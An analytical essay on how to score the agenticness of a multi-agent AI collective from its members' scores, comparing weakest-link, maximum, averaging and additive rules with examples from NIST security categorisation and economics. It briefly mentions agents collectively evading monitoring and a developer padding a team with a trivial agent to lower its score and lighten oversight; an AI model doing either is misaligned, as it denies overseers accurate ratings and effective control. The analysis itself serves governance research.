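# Scoring the agenticness of a multi-agent AI system from its members' scores

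## What is scored, and what an aggregation rule does

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions toward a goal and has some freedom in how it gets there. It may search the web, write and run code, or place an order. Agents differ widely in how much they do and how closely people watch them, and since 2023 researchers have proposed several frameworks for describing those differences. These frameworks all describe agenticness, the degree to which a system pursues complex goals over time and affects the world with little human direction. Each splits it into dimensions, such as autonomy or the complexity of the goals a system can handle.

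Developers also connect agents to one another. One agent might plan, a second write code and a third test it, with ordinary software passing work between them. A collective is such a group together with the code that connects it. If an assessor has already rated each member alone, they may be able to compute the collective's rating from those scores, or the collective may need its own assessment. An aggregation rule is a function that turns the members' scores on one dimension into a score for the collective. The choice of rule can matter more than any single member's score. For example, if four agents have autonomy scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, rules that all seem reasonable at first can give the collective a score anywhere from 1 to 10.

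### Three frameworks and their dimensions

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four characteristics that raise it:

- underspecification, or how far a system can reach a goal when nobody has spelled out the method;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
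- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time or rest on predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and assembles the notes. A more agentic system does all three when given the topic. They argue that a system with more of the characteristics, particularly in combination, has more agency, but they set no levels and call for metrics as future work.

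Later the same year, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues defined agenticness in an OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, as how far a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and under little direct supervision. Others have since borrowed this definition, which has four components. Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Environmental complexity is higher for a program that plays any board game expertly than for one that plays only chess. Adaptability distinguishes a human customer-service worker from a rule-based phone menu. Independent execution is the extent to which the system reliably reaches its goals without a human stepping in, as a car does when it drives itself under certain conditions.

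Unlike those two papers, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) provides a numeric scale, with six levels from 0 to 5, for each of four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. In the table, the principal is whoever directs the agent, normally a person or a group of people.

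| Level | Autonomy (A.0 to A.5) | Goal complexity (GC.0 to GC.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal, and so is not an agent |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
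| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves |
| 5 | Does every task with no oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones |

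In discussing the principal, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that direction may sometimes come from another AI system. A coding agent that takes detailed orders from a planning agent has little autonomy if the planner counts as its principal, but possibly a lot if only humans count. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as a principal before scoring any member.

Efficacy here means an agent's power to perceive and change its surroundings. The assessor makes two judgements, which a matrix combines into one level. The first is whether the agent can change nothing, a little, a substantial and lasting amount, or nearly everything. The second is whether its environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent reaches the real world only through people who interpret its output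 and act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles material things itself, sometimes irreversibly.

| Environment | Can change nothing | Can change a little | Can make substantial, lasting changes | Can change nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If the environments are numbered 0, 1 and 2 from top to bottom, and the degrees of impact 1, 2 and 3, starting with "a little", every level in the matrix above E.0 is the sum of its row and column numbers. One step toward the physical world therefore counts as much as one step up in causal power, though the definitions of the steps don't require this equal weighting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance and concede that the relative weights may need adjusting. The matrix also has no clear row for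 an agent that alters a live database with no human in between, since that agent is not in a simulation, does not work through people, and touches no tangible object.

Generality runs from a system that has mastered one game (G.1) to one that can do every human cognitive task (G.5). The paper calls an agent's four levels its agentic profile. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gets A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use has the same autonomy level as AlphaGo (A.3) and higher levels on the other three.

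### Planning horizon and impact

These schemes have no settled place for how far ahead a system plans or how much it can affect, though most people would want to score both as aspects of agenticness.

Chan and colleagues treat planning horizon as a separate characteristic. Shavit and colleagues mention long time horizons as one thing that makes an environment complex. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include planning horizon in goal complexity and suggest plan length as a proxy, measured by how long the tasks an agent completes reliably would typically take a human. This proxy is useful because it gives hours instead of levels. But a long plan can be simple, such as watering a plant every day for a year, so it makes sense to score planning horizon separately from goal complexity.

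The frameworks differ more on impact. Chan and colleagues consider its directness, meaning that no human comes between action and effect, and they say that autonomy corresponds most closely to this characteristic in their scheme. They still distinguish agency from autonomy, because many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, and so have autonomy without agency. Efficacy in the 2025 framework also measures the size of the effect, and accounts for human mediation through the choice of environment. Shavit and colleagues list no impact component.

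The frameworks also differ in their remaining dimensions. Adaptability appears only in the OpenAI list, and one framework makes generality a full dimension, while Shavit and colleagues treat the generality of a system's capabilities as conceptually separate from agenticness. Later work has not produced a common list. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposed five dimensions, including temporal coherence. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, organised a survey of metrics and benchmarks around the same five and observed that the word "agent" still lacks a standard definition. Autonomy, goal complexity, planning horizon and impact are the most useful dimensions for comparing rules for collectives, because each appears in at least one framework and each changes differently when agents combine.

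### Do the frameworks score collectives?

None of the three papers contains a rule for scoring a multi-agent system from its members' scores. Chan and colleagues mention AutoGPT, a program that chains together any number of calls to the model GPT-4, and count it as one increasingly agentic system. The OpenAI paper mentions agents that start other agents when it discusses shutdown, where it recommends that the original user should be able to stop every sub-agent too.

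The same paper comes closest to this problem when it discusses testing. Shavit and colleagues describe a developer who was building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service. The developer split the agent's work into information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and evaluated each separately. An agent that does well on every part may still fail to chain them together reliably, because rare failures compound over a long sequence. They see few better options than testing the agent end to end, which amounts to scoring the composed system directly. Their concern is reliability, and the parts are subtasks of one agent, so the lesson applies to the agenticness of a collective only by analogy.

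Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a definition on which an agent architecture may consist of several agents working together, and they cite the philosophical literature on group agents, from ant colonies to corporate boards. They leave open when one agent becomes a different agent and when somebody should draw up a new profile, calling these questions "complicated but important". The difficulty is practical, because the same software may look like one agent to the customer who bought it and four to the engineer who maintains it. Bent notes a recent paper in which the "agents" are a hierarchy of connected language models that makes medical decisions.

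### Two operations that are easy to confuse

The scores form a table with one row for each agent and one column for each dimension. An assessor can combine the numbers down a column to give the collective a score for one dimension, such as autonomy or impact, or along a row to reduce one agent's profile to a single figure. People who speak of "the agenticness score" of a multi-agent system have often done both, and the result can depend on which they did first.

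The order in which a rule takes the maximum and the average can change the result. For example, one agent might have autonomy 4 and impact 1, so nobody watches it but it can change very little, while another has autonomy 1 and impact 4, so it has wide powers under close supervision. Taking the higher score on each dimension first gives the pair 4 and 4, which average to 4. Averaging each agent's scores first gives 2.5 for both, so the maximum is also 2.5, a level and a half lower.

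From here on, "aggregation rule" means a rule that combines the members' scores within a single column, such as autonomy or impact. Combining scores along a row would require deciding how much autonomy is worth a given amount of impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid that question by leaving the profile as four separate levels. Keeping the columns separate also allows each to have its own rule, which is useful because the right rule for impact may not be the right one for autonomy.

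### The rules as formulas

The member scores on one dimension are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and the collective's score is X. The running example is a software team of four agents, each scored for autonomy from 0 to 5. The planner, which turns feature requests into tickets, scores 4 because it needs a human only in unusual circumstances. The coder scores 3 because it does most of its work alone but brings critical design decisions to a person. The tester scores 2 because an engineer stays on hand to take over. The deployer scores 1 because a human directly oversees everything it does except pushing a finished build to the servers.

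| Rule | Formula | Score for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 1 |
| Maximum | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 4 |
| Averaging | X = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 2.5 |
| Additive | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | 10 |

The averaging rule also has a weighted form, in which some members count for more. NIST, the US standards institute, has averaged autonomy scores. The additive result of 10 is above the scale's maximum of 5. An assessor could rescale it, since four agents can total at most 20, but the result would be 2.5 out of 5, the same as the average.

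Many formulas are superadditive. A rule is superadditive if X(S and T joined) ≥ X(S) + X(T) for any two groups S and T with no member in common, with a strict inequality in some cases. For example, a rule could add up the member scores and then add half a point for every pair of members. The planner and coder together would get 7.5, and the tester and deployer 3.5, for a total of 11. The full team would get 13, because joining the two groups creates four new pairs.

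All of these rules use only the member scores and any constants the assessor picks. On the structural view, that is too little information, because the system's score also depends on how people direct it and on its topology, meaning which members can send work, messages or approvals to which others. Two teams with identical member scores may therefore deserve different ratings.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at A.1, whereas one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for humans to override it. They do not apply this guidance to collectives, but if it were applied to the software team, the choice between minimum and maximum would determine which of these two kinds of oversight the team falls under.

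### Where the rules come from

The rules are much older than language models. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine. In an additive task, such as a tug of war, the group's potential is the sum of the individual efforts. In a compensatory task it is their average, as when people pool estimates and the errors partly cancel. A disjunctive task needs one answer from the group, so the potential depends on the best member, provided that the others recognise the answer as right. In a conjunctive task, such as roping up to climb a mountain, it depends on the weakest member. In a discretionary task, the group itself decides how to combine contributions. On this account the rule depends on the task, so the same group can need different rules for different tasks.

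Economists developed a similar list while studying public goods. Theorists had assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what a community's members provide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the minimum or the maximum. The minimum tends to apply where each person has a veto over the total, as when everyone is responsible for one link of a chain. The maximum, or best shot, tends to apply where there is one overwhelmingly important prize and anybody's attempt might secure it. These conditions are more useful for AI collectives than the formulas are, because an assessor can check whether each agent holds a veto over the outcome and whether any one agent can bring it about alone.

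A correction that Hirshleifer (1985) published under the same title has a formula for the cases in between. Sort the contributions from smallest to largest, give each place in the ranking a weight, and add up:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This formula gives the sum when every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule when the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Hirshleifer intended the formula for weights that fall as the contributions rise. If the software team's weights are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, for instance, the score is 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 3.25. The formula also gives the maximum when the last weight is 1 and the rest are 0, and the average when every weight is 1/n. The four rules in the table therefore differ only in how much the score at each rank counts.

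Steiner and Hirshleifer, who were not writing about agenticness, combine what members produce or contribute, such as pull on a rope or effort toward a common good. An autonomy level describes the terms on which an agent operates, and it is far from obvious that such terms add up the way effort does.

### Levels, units and unanimity

One problem with adding autonomy levels is that A.0 to A.5 form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. A.3 means more autonomy than A.2, but the scale doesn't define how the step from A.2 to A.3 compares in size with the step from A.3 to A.4. The digits only show the order, so any other labels in the same order would work as well.

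A second team of four could score 3, 3, 3 and 2. Its average is 2.75, so the averaging rule ranks it as more autonomous than the software team, which averages 2.5. If the six levels are relabeled 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order stays the same and no agent changes. But the software team's scores become 8, 4, 2 and 1, with an average of 3.75, and the second team's become 4, 4, 4 and 2, with an average of 3.5, so the software team now ranks higher. Sums reverse the ranking too, since both teams have four members. Relabeling can't reverse a ranking by minimum or maximum, because those rules pick out one member's level without doing arithmetic on it.

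A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units, as hours and dollars do. Relabelling is far more limited here. An assessor may switch from hours to minutes, but this multiplies every value by 60 and so doesn't change any comparison of sums. Some of the dimensions have levels based on measures of this kind, such as plan length in human working time. For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to empowerment, a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, and divide its range from 0 to 1 into bands with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67. The bands lose information, because they put agents at 0.34 and 0.66 on the same level but separate agents at 0.32 and 0.34. It is therefore better to keep the underlying quantity if the scores will be added.

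Adding scores is meaningful if they are on a ratio scale, but the sum may still be the wrong score for the system. For example, it is not obvious that two agents that can each complete a four-hour task can together complete an eight-hour task.

The other test for a rule is unanimity, which requires that if every member scores c, the collective also scores c. Four agents at A.2 get 2 from the minimum, the maximum and the average, but 8 from the sum. A rule satisfies unanimity exactly when its ranked weights add up to 1. Unanimity seems sensible for autonomy, though a defender of the structural view would reject it even there, because four closely monitored agents might together evade the monitoring. It is plainly wrong for other quantities, such as spending limits, because four agents that may each spend $100 from separate budgets can spend $400 together.

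Because the boundary between one agent and several is unsettled, a further check is whether a rule gives the same result however the members are grouped. Suppose an assessor treats the coder, tester and deployer as a single agent and averages their scores first. That gives 2, and averaging it with the planner's 4 gives 3, whereas the four-way average was 2.5. The minimum, maximum and sum are the same under any grouping. The average is unchanged only if each group is weighted by its number of members, and an assessor cannot count the members without first deciding what counts as one agent.

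## Scoring by the weakest or the strongest member

The weakest-link rule gives the software team an autonomy score of 1, and the maximum rule gives it 4. Both rules take one member's level and discard the rest, yet each is close to right for some systems. The weakest-link rule fits a chain of stages where a failure at any stage spoils the result. The maximum rule fits a group where one member can do the job alone or direct the others. The two rules are easiest to test on probabilities of success, because one can calculate the right answer and compare it with each rule's. The results apply only partly to autonomy levels, because these are not probabilities.

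### A chain in which every stage matters

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can destroy most of the product's value. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at the launch temperature. In the model, each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect to survive when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone whose work always costs it 5% of its value. If there are n tasks with one worker each, and capital stays at one unit, expected output is

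output = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly.

Kremer also assumes that a firm cannot make up for low quality with more workers, so two mediocre chefs do not replace one good chef. The weakest-link rule is most defensible under this assumption, because strength elsewhere cannot compensate for a bad stage. Kremer's model describes firms, and applying it to AI agents is a further step. The closest match is a pipeline in which each agent works on the previous agent's output and cannot repair it. If the coder writes a program that doesn't run, and neither the tester nor the deployer can fix code, the release fails however good the planner is.

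But Kremer's formula is a product, not a minimum. Suppose a job needs all five of its agents to succeed, and four succeed with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.5. The weakest-link rule gives 0.5. If the failures are independent, as Kremer assumes, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.33. So the weakest-link rule, which people tend to think of as harsh, is too generous here.

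The weakest agent's score never understates such a chain's chance of success. All five agents can succeed only when the weakest does, so their joint chance is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only if the other four succeed every time the weakest does. The joint chance is lowest, at 0.1, when no two agents ever fail on the same job, because their chances of failure then add up to 0.9. Agents that run on the same underlying model may well fail on the same inputs, in which case the true figure would be closer to 0.5 than the one calculated by assuming independence.

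The gap between the two formulas grows with the length of the chain. If twenty independent stages each succeed 95% of the time, they all succeed together only 36% of the time, while the minimum stays at 0.95. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of work in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts production by 75%. If every task started at the same quality, the minimum would fall by only 50%, because the second halving would not lower it further. Similarly, in the five-agent chain, raising one of the strong agents from 0.9 to 1 lifts the joint chance of success from 0.33 to 0.36 but does not change the minimum.

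A product is also less sensitive than a minimum to how an assessor divides the work. Kremer points out that one can count a waiter's work as a single task with a quality of 0.97, or split it into order-taking, serving and handling payment, each with a quality of about 0.99. The product is 0.97 either way, but the minimum rises from 0.97 to 0.99 even though the waiter has not improved. A developer could raise a system's weakest-link score in the same way, by splitting one agent into several. The minimum does give the same result whether an assessor takes it over the whole system at once or group by group, but this doesn't help if a group's minimum differs from the score the group gets when tested directly.

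Member scores come from testing each agent alone, but the system's ceiling is the weakest agent's chance of success inside the system, which other agents can raise above 0.5. Suppose the weakest agent is the coder, and the tester catches every failure and sends the work back for up to two more attempts. If the attempts are independent, the coder succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, and the joint chance rises to 0.57, above the coder's solo score. The weakest-link rule gives a reliable ceiling only when no other member can replace or repair the weakest one's work.

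Inspection between stages also makes the order of the stages matter. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers can detect a mistake and stop working on the defective item. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The most skilled workers end up at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more valuable work. Two pipelines with the same member scores in a different order could therefore have the same chance of success but lose different amounts of work when they fail.

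### When one member is enough

The maximum rule works best when the strongest member doesn't depend on the others. If the planner could write, test and release the software by itself, the other three agents would only save it effort, and the team could do at least as much as the planner alone. The rule works about as well if the planner can't write code but can direct agents that do. Those agents then serve as its tools, and giving a capable agent a tool, such as a calculator, wouldn't lower its rating. In both cases the planner must keep the freedom it had when it was assessed alone. If every release has to go through the deployer, and a person watches the deployer, the planner's 4 no longer describes how the team releases software.

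Kremer mentions a related arrangement in which two workers share a critical task, such as flying an airplane, and one serves as a backup in case the other fails. A worker's skill is then less valuable if the other worker is also skilled, so it is best to pair the most skilled workers with the least skilled. In a chain, skilled colleagues make a worker's skill more valuable because they are less likely to waste good work.

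Redundancy of this kind can lift a group well above its best member. If five agents each have a 0.3 chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

whereas the maximum rule gives 0.3. Whenever the strongest member succeeds, at least one member has succeeded, so the chance of at least one success is never below the highest individual chance. It is exactly 0.3 if all five agents succeed and fail on the same problems, which is a real possibility for five copies of one model. It could reach 1 if their successes overlapped little enough to cover every problem.

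| | All five must succeed (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5) | One success is enough (0.3 five times) |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule gives | 0.5 (minimum) | 0.3 (maximum) |
| True chance if independent | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Lowest possible chance | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Highest possible chance | 0.5 | 1 |

The 0.83 is the chance that at least one of the five attempts is right, and the group still has to find it. Steiner attached the same condition to tasks that need only one good answer. If the group picks one of the five answers at random, its chance of being right goes back to 0.3. If some member can pick out a right answer nine times in ten when there is one, the chance is about 0.75. How hard it is to recognise a right answer depends on the task. A good set of automated tests can often separate working code from broken code, but nobody can check a forecast of next year's sales today. An agent that tries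 passwords until one works can easily recognise success, so the extra attempts count almost in full.

### The high water mark

The US government uses the maximum rule in information security. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, sets out how federal agencies must rate their information systems by the harm a breach could do. Agencies rate three objectives separately: confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity (no unauthorised changes or destruction) and availability (access when people need it). The potential impact is low if a breach could be expected to have a limited adverse effect, moderate if a serious one, and high if a severe or catastrophic one.

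An agency first rates each type of information on a system. For each objective, the system then receives the highest rating of any type it holds, which NIST calls the high water mark. One example is a power plant control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation and holds both sensor data and routine administrative information.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
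|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| High water mark | Low | High | High |
| Final rating | Moderate | High | High |

The confidentiality rating in the last row is above the maximum because the plant's managers raise it from low to moderate. They consider moderate more realistic, since a breach could also disclose system-level information or processing functions. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that programs need protection as well as information, and that agencies could rate them too. For simplicity, NIST assumes that the information types already capture the worst case. A type of information can have a confidentiality rating of "not applicable", but a whole system can't, because every system has functions and information of its own to protect.

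FIPS 199 rates types of information, so applying it to agents is only an analogy. The analogy is useful, though, because a collective also has parts that nobody scored as members, such as message-passing code and stored passwords. Taking the highest member score leaves these parts out.

NIST Special Publication 800-60 (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008), the guide for applying the standard, tells agencies to find the high water mark for each objective, raise it where necessary and record their reasons. In the guide, NIST acknowledges that a system's rating will sometimes be higher than that of any information type on it, and names two main causes.

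One cause is aggregation. Information that is harmless in isolation can be highly sensitive in combination, either because a large quantity of one type reveals a pattern or because several innocuous types fit together. For example, an account number is more sensitive next to its owner's name. The other cause is the system's effect on other systems. A system that holds nothing important may give an intruder a way into others on the network, and air traffic control may depend on weather data that would matter little on its own. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024) is a working draft of a revision, and the existing guidance remains in force until the new version is complete.

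The guide also covers networks, which carry information for other systems but own none of it. A network takes the high water mark of the systems it supports. By analogy, an agent that only routes messages between others would take its impact rating from what passes through it, even if it can do very little alone.

The most established use of the maximum rule takes the highest part's score as a starting point and lets assessors raise it from there. This fits the arithmetic above, where a group with redundancy was at least as likely to succeed as its best member.

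The standard supports using the highest member score more strongly for impact than for autonomy. NIST tells agencies to generally assess impact without regard to safeguards that would limit the damage. An autonomy level largely describes a safeguard, which is how closely a person oversees the agent. The highest member level doesn't show whether a person who closely oversees one member could also stop the others.

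US agencies have also disagreed about how far to take the high water mark. Under the NIST guide, each objective gets its highest rating, and the highest of those three becomes the system's overall level, so the power plant's control system counts as high overall. The guide's stated reason is that a breach of one objective usually affects the others.

*Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) for US national security systems, kept the three separate ratings of FIPS 199 but rejected the single overall maximum. In the table of agents and dimensions, this means taking the maximum down each column but not along the row. Separate ratings let an agency match its security controls to each objective more precisely and leave fewer adjustments for later. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave an agent's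 profile as four separate levels, which has the same advantage.

### Why both rules work on levels

Low, moderate and high form an ordinal scale, as the autonomy levels do, and both rules survive a relabelling of such a scale. In symbols, if f is any relabelling that preserves the order,

min(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) = f(min(x₁, …, xₙ))

and the same holds for the maximum. An assessor can relabel the levels before or after applying the rule and get the same result. Kremer's product has no such freedom. It needs quantities that one can multiply, such as shares of value or probabilities, and the product of A.3 and A.2 means nothing.

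An ordinal scale also allows rules that use other ranks, such as the second-lowest or third-highest member's score, because relabelling the levels doesn't affect those rules either. The reason to choose the weakest or strongest member therefore has to come from how the system works. For example, the weakest member may be able to block everything, or the strongest may be able to act without the others.

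The members' levels must also be comparable. If the planner's vendor gives a 4 where the coder's vendor would give a 3, the planner could rank highest only because its vendor scores more generously. NIST requires agencies to apply the definitions of low, moderate and high in the context of each organisation, so a severe loss for a small office could be a limited one for a large department. This works when one agency rates its own system, but a collective built from several companies' agents would need a single assessor, or at least a shared set of tests.

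When scores are levels rather than probabilities, a chain still cannot score higher than its weakest member, but it may score lower. Suppose that level 3 for goal complexity required an agent to succeed on at least 80% of such goals. Five agents that each succeed 90% of the time would all qualify. If a goal needed all five and their failures were independent, the collective would succeed only 59% of the time, too low for level 3. The weakest-link rule would still give it a 3, as would the maximum and the average, since all three satisfy unanimity.

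### Objections to each rule

Under the weakest-link rule, a trivial member can lower the whole team's score. If the software team gains a fifth agent that only formats dates, exactly as instructed, that agent's autonomy level is 0 and the team's score drops from 1 to 0, though nothing else about the team has changed. A developer who wanted lighter oversight could add such an agent on purpose. The rule could count only members whose work the outcome depends on, which is close to Hirshleifer's condition that each person holds a veto over the total. But the assessor would then have to know which agents depend on which, and member scores don't contain that information. The narrower rule also fails if the date formatter is essential. Every report may need a correctly formatted date, but that does not give a person any control over what the other agents write.

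The maximum rule has the opposite problem with numbers, because it gives a thousand copies of an agent the same score as one, even when the copies can achieve much more together. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is nearly useless alone, but if a thousand copies try independently, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The rule may still be acceptable for some purposes. Each of a thousand agents at A.3 still needs a person's input on critical decisions, so a defender could say that the terms on which they work haven't changed. The defender could also record the number of copies next to the score, or raise the score by judgement as the NIST guide allows, but both remedies add information that the maximum leaves out.

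Each rule also gives the same score to teams that differ in ways most assessors would care about. A team with autonomy levels of 4, 1, 1 and 1 has the same maximum as a team of four at level 4, and the same minimum as a team of four at level 1.

### Precaution

A person might accept all this and still prefer the maximum rule out of caution. If it is much worse to underrate a dangerous system than to overrate a harmless one, the assessor should err high. Suppose we assign a loss of 9 to underrating a system and a loss of 1 to overrating it, and let p be the probability that the higher of two levels is correct. Choosing the lower level has an expected loss of 9p, and choosing the higher level has an expected loss of 1 − p. The higher level is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 0.1, even though it is probably wrong when p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

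This is a good argument for erring high, but it doesn't by itself justify the maximum rule. For the five-agent chain, the rule gives 0.9 when the true figure is at most 0.5, which is very cautious. But for five independent attempts with a 0.3 chance each, it gives 0.3 when the true figure is 0.83. The rule underrates systems whose members add to one another's reach, and someone who mainly fears underrating should be most worried about those systems.

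Whether a high or a low score is more cautious also depends on which mistake would be worse for the person using it. A regulator who fears that a collective will do harm unnoticed has reason to rate its autonomy high. A hospital deciding whether to leave the same collective unattended has reason to assume that it can handle less than it seems to, so the minimum of the members' scores may suit the hospital better.

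Overrating also causes problems. The NIST guide recommends grouping systems with similar ratings when planning for disasters, partly to avoid overprotecting the low-impact ones. If nearly every collective contains a highly autonomous agent, scoring by the maximum puts nearly all of them in the top category, and the rating no longer helps anyone decide where to send a limited number of human reviewers.

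Precaution can justify a known upward bias, but the score is then partly a policy choice and will mislead a reader who takes it for a measurement. The managers at the power plant, by contrast, raised the rating to make it more accurate. In its 2014 instruction, CNSS told agencies to adjust a system's controls, not its category, when managers merely wanted stricter or looser controls. An assessor could likewise record a best estimate of 2 for the software team's autonomy and still require the continuous monitoring that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for an agent at level 4.

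## Adding scores, and adding more for combination

The minimum and the maximum each depend on a single member's score, so most changes to a team don't affect them. Averages and sums depend on every member's score, but they require scores that can meaningfully be added, and they assume that members contribute separately. Superadditive rules drop the assumption of separate contributions and give a collective extra credit for what its members can do together.

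### How NIST averaged autonomy scores

The clearest precedent for averaging comes from robotics. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a scheme that a NIST-sponsored group of government laboratories, users and contractors developed over 17 workshops. The scheme rates unmanned systems, such as drones and driverless ground vehicles, on mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. The group wanted all three because a machine can be independent without doing much. For example, a washing machine runs a wash cycle without human help, but few people would call it highly autonomous.

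Each score is based on several metrics. Those for human independence include the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes and the level at which the operator gives orders, from steering the vehicle to assigning it a whole mission. An assessor breaks the mission into tasks and subtasks, applies the metrics to the lowest-level tasks and works upwards. The assessor can score a higher-level task by taking a weighted average of the scores beneath it or by applying the metrics to it directly. Huang and colleagues say that the choice between these methods needs further investigation.

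Their worked example is a reconnaissance mission with a subtask of moving to a standoff position. The subtask scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another, and the second metric has a weight of 1.2, so its overall score is

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The weights add up to 2.2, though, so a true weighted average would be 15.6 / 2.2, or about 7.1. With a divisor of 2, a task that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11, although the framework's reference levels stop at 10. The formula therefore violates unanimity. Huang and colleagues leave open whether weights should add up to a fixed number. Until better guidelines exist, they allow only weights of 0 and 1 for metrics and a weight of 1 for tasks.

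These averages mostly combine scores for a single system's tasks, so using them for the members of a collective is an extension. The framework handles teams differently. Its reference descriptions for mission complexity put subsystem skills at level 1, single-vehicle tasks at level 4, team missions at level 7 and missions for teams of teams at level 10. The metrics also include the number of vehicles and how far they collaborate. Teamwork therefore raises a mission's score directly, which averaging cannot do. If four vehicles each carry out level 4 tasks, their average is 4, while an assessor who scored the team's mission directly might well give it a 7. Huang and colleagues list as unresolved how the levels of low-level tasks should be reflected at higher levels.

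They also say that a minimum or maximum may sometimes work better than an average. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't support complex tactical behaviour, however good its tactics are, so they recommend using the lower of the two scores. They doubt that one number for all three axes would be useful, and the group's consensus was that such an index is over-simplified. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same total as 2, 5 and 8, but the second system does much simpler missions with much less human help.

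### Levels with unequal steps

Huang and colleagues concede that the steps between autonomy levels may be unequal and partly subjective, and some participants suggested a logarithmic scale. An average depends on the size of those steps, so relabelling the levels could reverse the software team's ranking against another team.

Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, surveyed the rules that survive every such relabelling. The arithmetic mean is not among them, but the median is, and so is any other rank. If a rule must also never fall when a member improves, and must give its result on the members' own scale, then it can use only minimums and maximums. (The exceptions are trivial rules that give every collective the bottom or top score.) These operations can be nested. For example, if a job needs the planner together with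 either the coder or the tester, an assessor could use

X = min(planner, max(coder, tester))

which gives the software team min(4, max(3, 2)) = 3. An assessor who wants to treat all members alike has even less choice, because only rules that pick out a single rank remain. All of these rules return the level of some actual member, so none of them can put a collective above its best one.

Averages make more sense for the quantities behind the levels, if the weights are right. Suppose one vehicle needs its operator for 1 hour of a 10-hour mission, and another for 1 hour of a 2-hour mission. Their shares of intervention time, 10% and 50%, average to 30%, but the operators worked for 2 hours out of 12, or about 17%. The correct weights are the lengths of the missions. An assessor can work this out from what the percentage means, but can't work out weights for autonomy levels from their definition.

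### When a sum is right

Adding the members' scores is sound if the scores are on a ratio scale, the contributions do not overlap, and no member changes what another contributes. Suppose two testing agents each search the same program for bugs, and one finds 60 alone while the other finds 50. Bug counts are on a ratio scale, but if the agents find 20 of the same bugs, they have found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 in total, not 110. If the first agent's notes then lead the second to another 10 bugs, the total is 100, and we could not have predicted those extra 10 from the solo counts.

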